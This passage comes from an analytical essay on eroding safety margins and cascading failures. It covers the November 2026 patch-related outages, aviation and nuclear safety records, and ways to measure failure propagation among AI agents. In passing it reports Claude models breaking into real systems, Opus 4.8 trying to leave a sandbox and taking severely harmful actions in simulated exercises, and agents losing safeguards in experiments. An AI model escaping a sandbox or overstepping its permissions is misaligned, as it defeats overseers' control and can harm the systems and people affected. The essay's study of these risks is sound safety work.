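- Divisions between departments keep warnings from those who could act on them. Several researchers who left AI companies said that products had taken priority over safety.
- Oversight loses its independence. AI companies largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

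According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing argued to regulators that a new flight-control system was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. The system differed in important ways on the 737 MAX. This case parallels the *Masked Erosion* experiments, because a company that reuses a harness on the grounds that it was safe with an earlier model makes a similar inference.

The Claude incidents provide some evidence for the theory and some against it. Anthropic had already described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its published reports on earlier models, much as engineers had recorded the erosion of the shuttle's seals. Its pre-release checks did not show how severe the problem had become. After the incidents, however, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, gave METR access for an independent investigation, and withdrew its first explanation that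 the incidents were mainly operational failures. It would have had little reason to do any of this if it had come to see such behaviour as normal.

Barkett and colleagues raise several objections to their own argument. The full evidence for normalisation appears only after a disaster, when investigators can see which small decisions led to it. Until then, the same facts are consistent with companies learning and adapting. People who work on AI safety are more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough if the organisation stays the same. It is also harder to recognise a warning sign in an AI model than to measure wear on a rubber seal.

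The choice of cases is another weakness. All three ended in disaster, so they show how the process works but not how often it leads to an accident, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. Deadlines and separate departments are common at large companies, most of which do not have catastrophes, so finding them at an AI company is weak evidence that it is drifting toward one.

Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of AI companies' safety policies as a partial test. If the companies are learning, changes should follow new information about safety. If deviance is becoming normal, changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the rules should become more permissive. The published revision histories would already allow this comparison, but Barkett and colleagues leave it to future work.

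## Outages caused by the fixes themselves

Growth and the erosion of safeguards use up margin over months or years. A fix can also do harm directly if a software update contains a mistake that stops the computers it was meant to protect. This can happen even when they have plenty of spare capacity and nobody has added load.

Outages should be rarest just after a burst of repairs if growth slowly uses up the margin that repairs add, but most common then if the repairs themselves cause outages.

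In November 2026, software fixes seemed to cause a run of outages in the United States. Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, several banks and the National Security Agency all had serious failures within six days. Officials and security experts blamed a rush to patch software flaws, which AI tools were finding much faster than before.

### The outages of 12 to 17 November

Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news*, a review by the reliability specialist Lorin Hochstein, collects what companies and journalists had said about nine incidents. It gives no cause for three of them, at Anthropic, the hotel company Marriott and United Airlines. The table leaves out Anthropic and Marriott:

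| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported trigger | Link to a security patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov | Microsoft | Email, Teams and other services | Defect from a July update, under heavy load | None reported |
| 13 Nov | FAA | Air traffic communications | New router | None reported |
| 13 Nov | Workday | Consistency of customer data | Backup site writing to live databases | None reported |
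| 16 Nov | United | Pilots' apps, messaging and aircraft weight data | Unknown | None reported |
| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase | Zelle payments | Software bug | Alleged, without details |
| 17 Nov | NSA | Classified internal network | Patches for the PHP programming language | Confirmed by officials |
| 17 Nov | Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay | Internal update | None reported |

Microsoft's outage is the best documented. In July, the company updated its gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to email and other services. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update contained a defect that could make a server use up its processing capacity and memory under load. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had tested mainly on weaker ones. The update passed testing and ran worldwide without trouble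 for more than three months.

On 12 November, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, traffic from Teams had shifted to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. In its final incident report, Microsoft (2026) said this combination was within normal operating limits and would have been harmless without the defect.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the defect could stay hidden. Suppose the servers normally run at 60% of capacity at peak times. Losing 14% of them raises the load on the rest to about 70%, and 10% more traffic raises it to 77%. Healthy servers could handle that, but servers with a defect that makes them freeze at 75% would fail. The July update would have cut the margin from 40 percentage points to 15, and nobody would have noticed until the load first passed 75% in November.

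The failure then spread because automated systems sent each unresponsive server's traffic to another server, which hit the same defect. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. When servers came back, the waiting traffic made them fail again, as The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) describes. Undoing recent updates did not help because the defect was months old, so engineers had to write a new update. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to Redmond's *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026).

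This was both a common-cause failure and a cascade. All the servers shared a flaw, and each failure put more load on the remaining servers. Rerouting helped the failure spread, though it is a sensible response when the fault is confined to one server.

The July update was less clearly a repair. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) quotes the technology site The Register calling it a fix, but Hochstein found no report connecting it to a security flaw.

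### A new router and a patched network

The FAA stopped departures nationwide on the afternoon of 13 November. Its engineers suspected a newly installed router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. King (2026) reported in *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* that a wrong setting on the router had flooded slower, older systems across the country with data. According to AiSeek's *FAA ground stop on Nov. 13 disrupted about 18,000 flights* (2026), a news summary from 1 December, the cause was an incompatibility between two router models, which a recent change from copper to fibre cables had made worse. Communications and radar became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 centres for high-altitude traffic.

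*FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) puts flight cancellations at nearly 20,000. But EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) gives the FAA's count of about 12,462 for the day and notes that the ground stop did not cause all of them.

The FAA was modernising its network rather than responding to an incident. The toy model of growth and repair leaves out the risk of installing planned upgrades like this, so in the model they only make a system safer. A faster part can also overload the slower parts connected to it. The FAA halted further router installations, which prevents a repeat but delays the replacement of old equipment.

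This kind of failure also happens in systems without AI. eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* describes an earlier FAA outage that began eight minutes after technicians started replacing a router. They took about three hours to find the cause, partly because the alarms for an overloaded processor had not sent any alerts.

The NSA outage is the only one with a confirmed link to security patching. In October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, and the NSA itself issued an advisory recommending them. *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that US agencies told organisations to update at once or take their systems offline. On 17 November, the NSA's own classified network began to fail,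 and the disruption lasted three days. According to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026), Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said some systems had not come back up as expected after patching.

Recovery was slow partly because so many people had to log in again. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that the agency staggered its employees' arrivals because logging in strained the network more than anything else. Microsoft's returning servers had the same problem on a larger scale. A system may have enough capacity for a normal day but not for a restart.

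The NSA case does not clearly fit the idea of a rushed patch, because the outage came almost four weeks after the October advisory. If the agency installed the patches the week of the outage, it had time to test them first. It may instead have installed them quickly and had trouble later, when the systems restarted.

AI's role in this case is also uncertain. The Next Web reported in October that security researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. But in November, Matishak wrote that it was still unknown whether AI had found the vulnerability that prompted the NSA's patching.

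### Whether rushed patching caused the wave

Bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had caused that week's outages, according to three unnamed people cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the NSA and bank outages to faulty patching (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption. But Clayton told a House committee that he had seen no indication that the outages were related.

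These statements do not necessarily conflict, because separate organisations could each have had trouble with patches without one outage causing another. JPMorgan's reported software bug could also have come from a patch. But nobody has publicly identified the patch responsible except in the NSA's case, and the explanations from Microsoft, the FAA and Workday do not involve a security patch.

The evidence that patching has increased is much stronger. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, states that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. That count came from the security company Qualys. Stanciuc cites the Wall Street Journal's figure of about 1,400 flaws in Microsoft's October update, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

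The number of flaws Microsoft fixed rose nearly twentyfold from November 2025 to November 2026 but about eightfold from October to October, mostly because the 2025 counts were so different. The November ratio implies only about 60 flaws in November 2025, barely a third of the October count, so the eightfold increase is probably the more cautious guide. Microsoft also fixed fewer flaws in November 2026 than in October, so the number of patches alone does not explain the timing of the outages.

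Microsoft combines many corrections in each monthly update, so eight times as many flaws may mean larger updates rather than eight times as many installations. A larger update gives testers more to check and makes the faulty part harder to find if something breaks.

Forlini reported that Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing. Such patches change basic components that other software depends on, so one faulty patch can stop many programs.

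### How many outages the extra patches could cause

The number of patch-caused outages depends on how many patches engineers install and how often a patch breaks something. The counts from Microsoft's updates cover only the number of patches. If one patch in 1,000 causes a serious outage, a company that installs 60 a month will have one outage about every 17 months. At 1,200 patches a month, it will have more than one outage a month, even though each patch is as reliable as before. If haste also doubles the failure rate, it will have between two and three a month.

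Faulty fixes also need fixes of their own, as Microsoft's July update did. Suppose a share $b$ of all fixes introduces one new flaw that engineers must correct later, and some of those corrections are faulty too. To deal with $N$ original flaws, engineers will need

$$N(1+b+b^2+\dots)=\frac{N}{1-b}$$

fixes in total. For 1,200 flaws, that is about 1,263 fixes if 5% are faulty and 1,500 if 20% are. The sum has the same form as the average size of a cascade, but $b$ describes engineers' mistakes, not failures spreading through a system. A company could have a high $b$ while λ was close to zero.

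Leaving flaws unpatched is also risky. Reuters quoted Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck, who counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. If a break-in did as much damage as an outage, installing a patch with a greater than 1.4% chance of causing an outage would on average do more harm than good. The break-even point for a given company could be much lower, since attackers who exploit a flaw don't attack everyone who has it. It could also be much higher if a break-in does far more damage than an outage, or if attackers would have exploited more flaws had nobody patched them. Engineers can make fewer risky changes by first patching the flaws that attackers are using and testing the other patches for longer.

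Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects the surge to peak and then decline as organisations fix the underlying problems. This would happen if patches removed flaws faster than new software added them. If companies also use AI to write much more software, new flaws could replace the old ones and the high rate of patching could continue. The argument about grids also depends on how growth compares with repair, but here frequent repair itself causes outages.

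### Harm from maintenance and new rules

A repair can reduce margin even if it works perfectly. In October, engineers at a Google data centre in Europe found a problem during a routine generator test. To repair it, they opened the circuit breaker on one of the site's two independent power feeds. The site could run on the other feed, but it temporarily had less redundancy. According to Hochstein's account, the power outage that followed involved an unrelated cable fault. Microsoft was also short of gateway capacity on 12 November because of planned maintenance, according to its final report. More frequent repairs mean more time with reduced margin, unless engineers add enough capacity to cover the work.

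Rules can have similar side effects. Hochstein also describes an incident at eMudhra, a company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to check websites. eMudhra had to meet several security requirements, including one to keep secret keys in special hardware, while also dealing with late deliveries and a deadline for a change in Google's rules. To save time, its engineers created the keys for their American and European sites in India and planned to move them later. During a rehearsal of the transfer, a mistake in their script cut a key down to a single byte, which has only 256 possible values. Each requirement was reasonable, but together they encouraged a workaround that the people who wrote them hadn't planned for.

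New rules for AI agents can also interfere with ordinary work. In the *Masked Erosion* experiments, an agent allowed only a few steps per task finished far fewer ordinary tasks when it had to follow its safeguards. The researchers designed that test to make safeguards especially burdensome, so the loss would usually be smaller. But the loss still gives users a reason to remove a rule or work around it, much as eMudhra's engineers did.

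Retraining can have wider side effects because it changes the model itself. In Anthropic's simulated security exercises, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to leave the sandbox less often than Opus 4.7 but took severely harmful actions more often. However, the models differed in many ways, so this comparison does not show that a fix for the first problem caused the second. To test for such an effect, a developer would have to retrain a model on one failure, change nothing else, and rerun every test the original model had passed.

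AI agents may also carry out repairs. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein predicted that some companies will let agents fix outages without asking anyone. He expected this to work in many cases, but worried that agents might face a failure too complicated for them and make it worse before a person gets involved. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents kept making changes. Microsoft's much simpler automation has already spread a failure by following its normal instructions.

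### Why a cluster of outages is not evidence of criticality

Some clustering happens by chance. If unrelated outages large enough for national news occurred about once a week, three or more would fall within the same six days about three times a year, but nine would be extremely unlikely. However, reporters probably looked harder for outages after the Microsoft and FAA failures, and they might not normally have covered a week in which people could not sign in to Marriott's website.

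Shared causes can also produce a cluster. Many organisations use the same software and learn of its flaws on the same day, so they may install the same patch in the same week. If the patch is faulty, their systems will fail together even if λ is zero.

Evidence of criticality would have to show that failures were spreading more easily. One sign would be an outage at one organisation setting off outages at others, for example if Microsoft's failure had stopped a bank's payment system, which had then stopped an airline's. In the November wave, the documented failures spread only within single organisations. Microsoft's customers lost their email, but the reports do not describe the customers' own systems failing and bringing down others.

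Another sign would be that large outages took less and less to start. Microsoft's outage cannot show such a trend because it is a single event, and the July defect is enough to explain why conditions within normal limits disabled most of the gateway. The engineers' correction partly tests whether the defect was the whole problem. If it was, the gateway should now tolerate the same loss of capacity and the same traffic. If growing demand had also been reducing its margin, similar outages should return with different causes, each started by a smaller disturbance than the last.

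## Industries where fixing after accidents lowered risk

Repairs after accidents can make an industry safer even as it grows. Commercial aviation has expanded for half a century while engineers and regulators have made changes after each crash, and flying has become far safer. Nuclear power also became safer by most measures, but researchers disagree about whether its reforms reduced the risk of the worst accidents.

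### The fall in aviation risk

Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, measures the risk of flying as the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die. MIT News' *Study* lists his estimates, the latest of which he made with Jan Reig Torra:

| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
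| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk of death per boarding fell by about 7% a year, to 1/39 of its original level. At that rate, total deaths also fall unless boardings grow by more than about 7.5% a year.

Airline deaths in 2025 were twice the five-year average, mainly because of one crash, but the number of fatal accidents was close to average. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board. At the five-year average rate, that many flights would have had about seven fatal accidents. One crash, Air India flight 171, killed 241 people. By comparison, only 153 passengers died from 2018 to 2022 in all the countries that Barnett placed in his two safest groups, which include India. Because one crash can kill more people than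 five years of other accidents, even five years of data can be misleading.

Longer comparisons still show progress. There was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The rate of all accidents hardly changed, averaging 1.31 per million flights over the past ten years and 1.27 over the past five, according to IATA's *Safety Report* (2026). This pattern is the opposite of the one in the OPA experiment, where large blackouts became more common when operators suppressed small ones. Part of the difference comes from IATA's $1 million damage threshold for accidents, which has not risen with inflation since 2005, so the count now includes milder mishaps.

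### Why flying became safer

Barnett credits better technology (such as systems that warn pilots of a possible collision), extensive training, and the work of US regulators and accident investigators. He measured the results but did not test these explanations. Four features of aviation probably helped.

Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, the country where an accident happens must investigate it, with or without the airline's permission, and report the findings. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the treaty requires. Africa had the lowest completion rate, 19%, and the highest accident rate, but Russia and its neighbours in the Commonwealth of Independent States had the highest completion rate, 81%, and the second-highest accident rate. Local investigations cannot, then, explain most of the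 difference in accident rates between regions. Airlines around the world fly the same types of aircraft, so they can also learn from reports written elsewhere.

When investigators find a dangerous fault in an aircraft type, regulators can order every operator of that type to correct it. By contrast, the OPA model upgrades only the lines that overloaded. But a fleet-wide repair has to come before the fault causes another accident. A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first, before Boeing had corrected the flight-control system involved in both.

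Pilots and air traffic controllers also report near misses, which gives engineers problems to fix even when crashes are rare. This makes safety improvements less dependent on accidents than in the grid models, where fewer blackouts meant fewer upgrades.

Finally, one crash rarely causes another, so λ between aircraft is close to zero. Adding flights also barely pushes any one aircraft closer to its limits. Preventing a crash therefore doesn't add stress to the rest of the fleet, whereas preventing a small blackout can add stress to a growing grid. Runways and air traffic control are exceptions because they become more crowded as traffic grows. MIT News notes that near-collisions on US runways have recently made headlines.

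Even so, lessons from accidents do not spread automatically. Passengers in the least safe of Barnett's three groups of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group, although risk had roughly halved in the least safe group too. Airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The audited airlines may have had more money, newer aircraft or stricter regulators, so the audit may explain only part of the gap.

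### Nuclear accidents became rarer, but not necessarily milder

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and estimated the cost of each, counting each death as $6 million. For accidents costing at least $20 million, the rate per reactor had fallen since the 1970s. It dropped sharply after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 and then levelled off at two or three accidents a year for every thousand reactors.

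The distribution of costs changed around 1980, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania:

| | Before 1980 | After 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents costing at least $20 million | 44 | 59 |
| Median cost | $283 million | $77 million |
| Upper tail | Roughly exponential | Power law |

In the later period, accidents at least ten times as costly were only about 3.5 times rarer. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry introduced control-room simulators, new emergency procedures and a risk model for each plant. Wheatley and colleagues asked whether such improvements had suppressed moderate accidents but made extreme ones more likely. That would resemble the OPA result on small blackouts.

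The data do not establish this. A heavier tail means that very costly accidents make up a larger share of accidents, not that they happen more often. If accidents became a tenth as frequent and the share of very costly ones tripled, very costly accidents would happen 30% as often as before. Wheatley and colleagues also thought the industry began reporting more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median cost even if safety stayed the same.

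Another possibility is that repairs worked where engineers made them but did not reach the plants that failed later. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, identify an earlier warning for each of the three major accidents:

- At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, a relief valve stuck open, as one did at Three Mile Island two years later.
- A reactor at Leningrad, of the same type as those at Chernobyl, lost coolant from a fuel channel and released radiation in 1975.
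- Flooding at the Blayais plant in France cut off outside power in 1999. France improved its protection against floods, but a tsunami flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant 12 years later.

The history of nuclear power also offers a rough test of whether growth offset the safety gained from repairs. If it did, the accident rate should have fallen faster after the number of reactors stopped growing around 1990. Instead, the rate no longer showed a clear decline. This is evidence against growth in the number of reactors as the main source of stress, but stress may still have risen because the remaining reactors were used more heavily. US plants produced about 60% of their maximum output in the 1980s and 80% to 90% after 2000.

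### Disputes over the nuclear data

The estimated costs are very uncertain. The 2015 draft put Chernobyl at roughly $30 billion. Hakner (2016) reports in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* that the published study expanded the list to 216 events and raised Chernobyl's cost to $259 billion. The researchers still concluded that the industry had suppressed moderate-to-large accidents but had not ruled out extreme ones. They estimated that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima was more likely than not once or twice a century.

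The apparent trend also depends on which accidents are counted. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, examined Sovacool's earlier list of 99 accidents. Of these, 54 were in the United States, compared with about 15 expected from the rate in other countries. Either US reactors had more accidents or people found and recorded more of them. Rose and Sweeting still found that operators had learned from experience, with the chance of an accident falling from about 1% per reactor per year in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010. A much shorter list from The Guardian showed no obvious improvement.

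Wheatley and Sornette later helped build a database of about 900 events, which they described as much better than Sovacool's. In it, Three Mile Island cost $110–225 billion and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama cost $32–54 billion. Both accidents happened before 1980, so these figures would give the earlier period a heavy tail as well. But most of the money went on retrofitting other reactors. Without the retrofits, Three Mile Island cost about $10–25 billion and Browns Ferry a few billion. Whether the tail became heavier after 1980 therefore depends partly on whether one counts retrofits as damage.

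Near misses provide a larger sample. The US nuclear regulator began analysing them systematically in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). For each near miss, analysts estimate the probability $p_i$ that it would have ended in damage to the reactor core. The frequency of core damage is then approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i}{\text{reactor-years of operation}}$$

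If reactors had ten near misses in 100 reactor-years, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of damaging the core, the estimated rate of core damage is one per 10,000 reactor-years.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, used this method to estimate that the frequency in the United States fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, which they attributed to retrofits and learning. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, found that the risk of unplanned outages at US reactors also fell after the accident. These outages usually begin with an emergency shutdown, which strains the equipment.

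The hundredfold figure relies on risk models that may miss important dangers. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledged that the regulator's models did not capture 30% of significant US near misses between 2000 and 2010. One of the four researchers also works at a Swiss nuclear plant. Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, go further and call such safety assessments fundamentally implausible.

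The worst accidents may also remain possible even when average risk falls. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) analysed a newer and larger set of near misses and still found that the most severe events formed a separate, runaway group. It attributed 95% of the risk to exogenous factors, meaning causes outside the system.

There is fairly good evidence that repairs made nuclear accidents less frequent. The evidence that repairs made the worst accidents more likely is much weaker, because it depends on a handful of events whose costs are disputed.

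### Amalberti's argument about very safe systems

René Amalberti, a French physician who led human-factors work for Europe's aviation regulators in the 1990s, argued in 2001 that adding rules after each accident eventually stops helping. When a system is very safe, its few remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of small events, so a rule that would have prevented the last accident is unlikely to prevent the next one. Regulators keep adding rules but seldom remove any, and staff may have to break some of them to get their work done. Suppressing every small error also keeps people from learning from it. Amalberti thought these effects kept risk from falling below about five disasters per ten million units of activity, such as flights. He returned to the subject in *The Demand for Safety and Its Paradoxes* (2013).

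Aviation has since become safer than that limit. One fatal accident per 5.6 million flights is about 1.8 per ten million, just over a third of the rate at which Amalberti expected progress to stall. This refutes his number, but it does not show that the added rules caused the improvement. Better aircraft and training may have lowered the rate even if the added rules did no good.

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) gives a different kind of reply, to another critic of conventional safety work, Erik Hollnagel. Hollnagel contrasts the usual approach of investigating what goes wrong with studying what normally goes right. Leveson wrote that his description of the usual approach matched almost nothing in 40 years of safety engineering. Engineers also look for hazards while designing a system. If they do this well, they have options besides adding another rule after an accident or doing nothing.

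*Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (Elvik and Voll, 2014) examines Amalberti's questions using data from Norwegian railways. Accidents per train-kilometre fell by more than 80% from 1962 to 2011, with no clear sign that progress had ended. However, traffic grew little over that period, so this is not a strong test of whether repairs can keep up with growth.

Other evidence from the railways supports parts of Amalberti's argument. Trains passed about 700 stop signals a year, many of them faulty, and none of these events had caused a collision since 2000. Automatic train control (ATC) brakes the train if the driver does not, and some drivers had come to rely on it. One told researchers, "you use ATC now and then for automatic stopping". A rule can also create a new way to fail. In 2010, a set of empty container wagons rolled out of a yard where staff did not know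 they were supposed to set the parking brakes. In 1993, a driver forgot to release a parking brake, then stopped and released it from outside. The locomotive rolled away and hit a passenger train, killing several people.

Near-miss reports were also hard to interpret. They rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011, which could mean that dangers were increasing, that staff were catching more of them, or that staff had become more willing to report them. Elvik and Voll could not tell which explanation was right. A rising count of AI incidents would be equally ambiguous.

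### Which conditions AI deployment meets

In the toy model of growth and repair, risk keeps falling only if repair outpaces growth. The histories of aviation and nuclear power suggest six conditions that make this more likely:

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | AI deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators do not need the operator's consent | Yes | Varies by country | Mostly no |
| Fixes reach all similar systems | Mostly | Often not across borders | Partly |
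| Near misses lead to fixes | Yes | Yes in the United States | Partly |
| One failure rarely causes others | Yes | Mostly, though one tsunami disabled three reactors | Depends on how agents are connected |
| Designs last long enough for lessons to remain useful | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Someone counts how much the system is used | Flights and boardings | Reactor-years | No common measure |

Outsiders have investigated AI incidents mostly at the companies' invitation. Anthropic gave METR access after Claude models broke into real systems, whereas an airline must admit crash investigators. The UK AI Security Institute published a detailed analysis of an incident in its own tests, which shows that a public body can do this work when it has the records.

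A developer that retrains a shared model can spread a fix faster than airlines could modify thousands of aircraft, but the fix does not reach other developers' models or customers' own prompts and permissions. A lesson that one company doesn't share could have as little effect elsewhere as the flood at France's Blayais nuclear plant had on flood protection at Fukushima.

Companies can also learn from near misses, since agents leave detailed records. Anthropic searched its transcripts for similar behaviour only after the security incidents came to light. It is unclear how many companies investigate actions that a filter blocked, or estimate the harm those actions would have done.

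AI deployments differ most in how isolated their agents are. An agent that works alone with few permissions can fail without affecting others, as an aircraft can. Agents that read and trust each other's messages can all fail because of one error, as in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. Even isolated agents can fail together if they use the same flawed model, much as 737 MAX aircraft shared a design flaw.

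Lessons from an accident become outdated sooner when the system changes quickly. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, while an AI deployment can change within months. A replacement model may have fewer of the old faults, but engineers have less time to discover its new ones.

All of this is hard to check because there is no common measure of use. Barnett can divide deaths by boardings, but collections of AI incidents usually leave out the tasks that went well. A company could calculate serious incidents per million agent tasks from its own records, but it would also need to track the length of the tasks and the agents' permissions. Otherwise, a shift toward short, harmless tasks would look like an improvement in safety.

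## How to detect and prevent a drift toward criticality

A company could count serious incidents per million agent tasks and still not know whether one failure was becoming more likely to cause others. If its agents were nearing a critical point, three measurements should change:

- The propagation rate λ, estimated from records of which failures led to others, would rise from one quarter to the next.
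- Large incidents would become a bigger share of all incidents, giving the distribution of sizes a heavier tail.
- Tests that remove safeguards one at a time would find serious harm after fewer removals.

The removal tests could give the earliest warning, because they work even when nothing has gone wrong. In the *Masked Erosion* experiments, some agents lost several safeguards while causing almost no harm. The tail of the incident sizes would probably give the latest warning, because very large incidents are rare. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, studied nine years of outages on a grid with about 200 lines. They found that estimating λ from one year of data predicted cascades of more than five outages more precisely than counting such cascades for nine years. This comparison assumes that engineers already know how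 many lines tend to fail at the start of a cascade.

Any of these measurements can mislead. Better record-keeping reveals more links between failures and so raises the estimate of λ. Wider permissions make each mistake more damaging, which can produce a heavier tail even if λ is zero. A fall in margin together with a rise in λ would be more convincing evidence of drift, provided the company had not changed how it measured them.

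### Estimating λ from counts of failures

Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, estimated λ from 8,864 line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. They started a new cascade after any gap of more than an hour between outages and, within a cascade, a new stage after any gap of more than a minute.

| Stage | Outages | Outages per outage in the previous stage |
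|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6,254 | – |
| 1 | 1,143 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 434 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 227 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 155 | 0.68 |

The last column is λ at each stage. It starts low because most initial outages cause nothing further, then levels off at roughly 0.75 in long cascades. To get a single figure for the whole grid, one calculates

$$\lambda\approx\frac{\text{failures that followed from an earlier failure}}{\text{all failures}}$$

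which here is 2,610/8,864, or 0.29. This average hides how λ rises during a cascade. Dobson later proposed an index that avoids the problem. It measures how quickly the number of cascades falls as their length increases, and it gives the odds of small, medium and large cascades.

A company could make the same calculation for AI agents. Suppose it records 1,000 failures in a year. Of these, 700 began independently, 200 followed directly from one of those 700, and 100 came later in a chain. λ is then the 200 + 100 failures that followed from others divided by the total of 1,000, or 0.3.

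Missed links make the estimate of λ too low. If investigators find only half of the links, 150 of the later failures will seem to have begun independently, and the estimate will fall to 0.15. Missing half of the links matters much more near the critical point. A true λ of 0.9 would appear as 0.45, and the company would expect cascades to average about 2 failures when they actually averaged 10.

Common-cause failures can make the estimate too high. Suppose a faulty model update makes another 200 agents fail in one afternoon. None of these failures caused another, so λ is now 300/1,200, or 0.25. An analyst who inferred causes from timing might treat the earliest of the 200 as the cause of the other 199 and get 499/1,200, or 0.42.

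In power grids, Ren and Dobson's one-minute rule partly separates failures with a shared cause from failures that spread. It groups line outages that occur within a minute of each other into one stage. When a fault at a junction disconnected several lines at once, the rule put all of them in the initial stage, so they did not inflate λ. The rule would work badly for AI agents. An error can pass between agents in seconds, so the rule could group a real cascade into a single stage. It would also mistake a faulty update that reached agents over several hours for a cascade, even though the failures had a shared cause.

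Agents' logs offer a better method, because they can show which messages each agent read. To test whether one agent's failure caused another's, a company could rerun the second agent's task several times without the first agent's faulty output. If the second agent failed just as often, the first agent's output would not be the cause. Power companies cannot rerun a blackout this way. However, a rerun task may still differ from the original in ways that matter.

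Missing records are a further problem, and records may be poorest for the worst incidents. Ren and Dobson had to leave out about 260 outages from two days of severe faults because the data did not include their times. There were only 396 other outages in the nine years.

A company also needs data on enough cascades to estimate λ accurately. With about 25 cascades, Ren and Dobson's estimate typically had an error of 0.14, too large to distinguish a λ of 0.3 from one of 0.4. Halving the error takes four times as many cascades, so reducing it to 0.035 would take about 400.

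### What AI incident databases count

Public databases show a rising number of AI incidents. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. The database added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April, and 148 from May to July (the last figure is from Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Its numbering had reached 1697 by September.

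These figures partly reflect how the editors searched. Atherton, who writes the roundups, noticed reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and searched older local news for more. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Without them, the rise over the previous quarter would be 22% instead of 36%, although the editors had also searched Balkan news in that earlier quarter. Some entries describe much older events, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that even the totals for past years keep changing.

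Most of the entries also have little to do with cascades among agents. Atherton placed only 11 of the 148 in the group covering agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The largest group, scams and impersonation, had 27.

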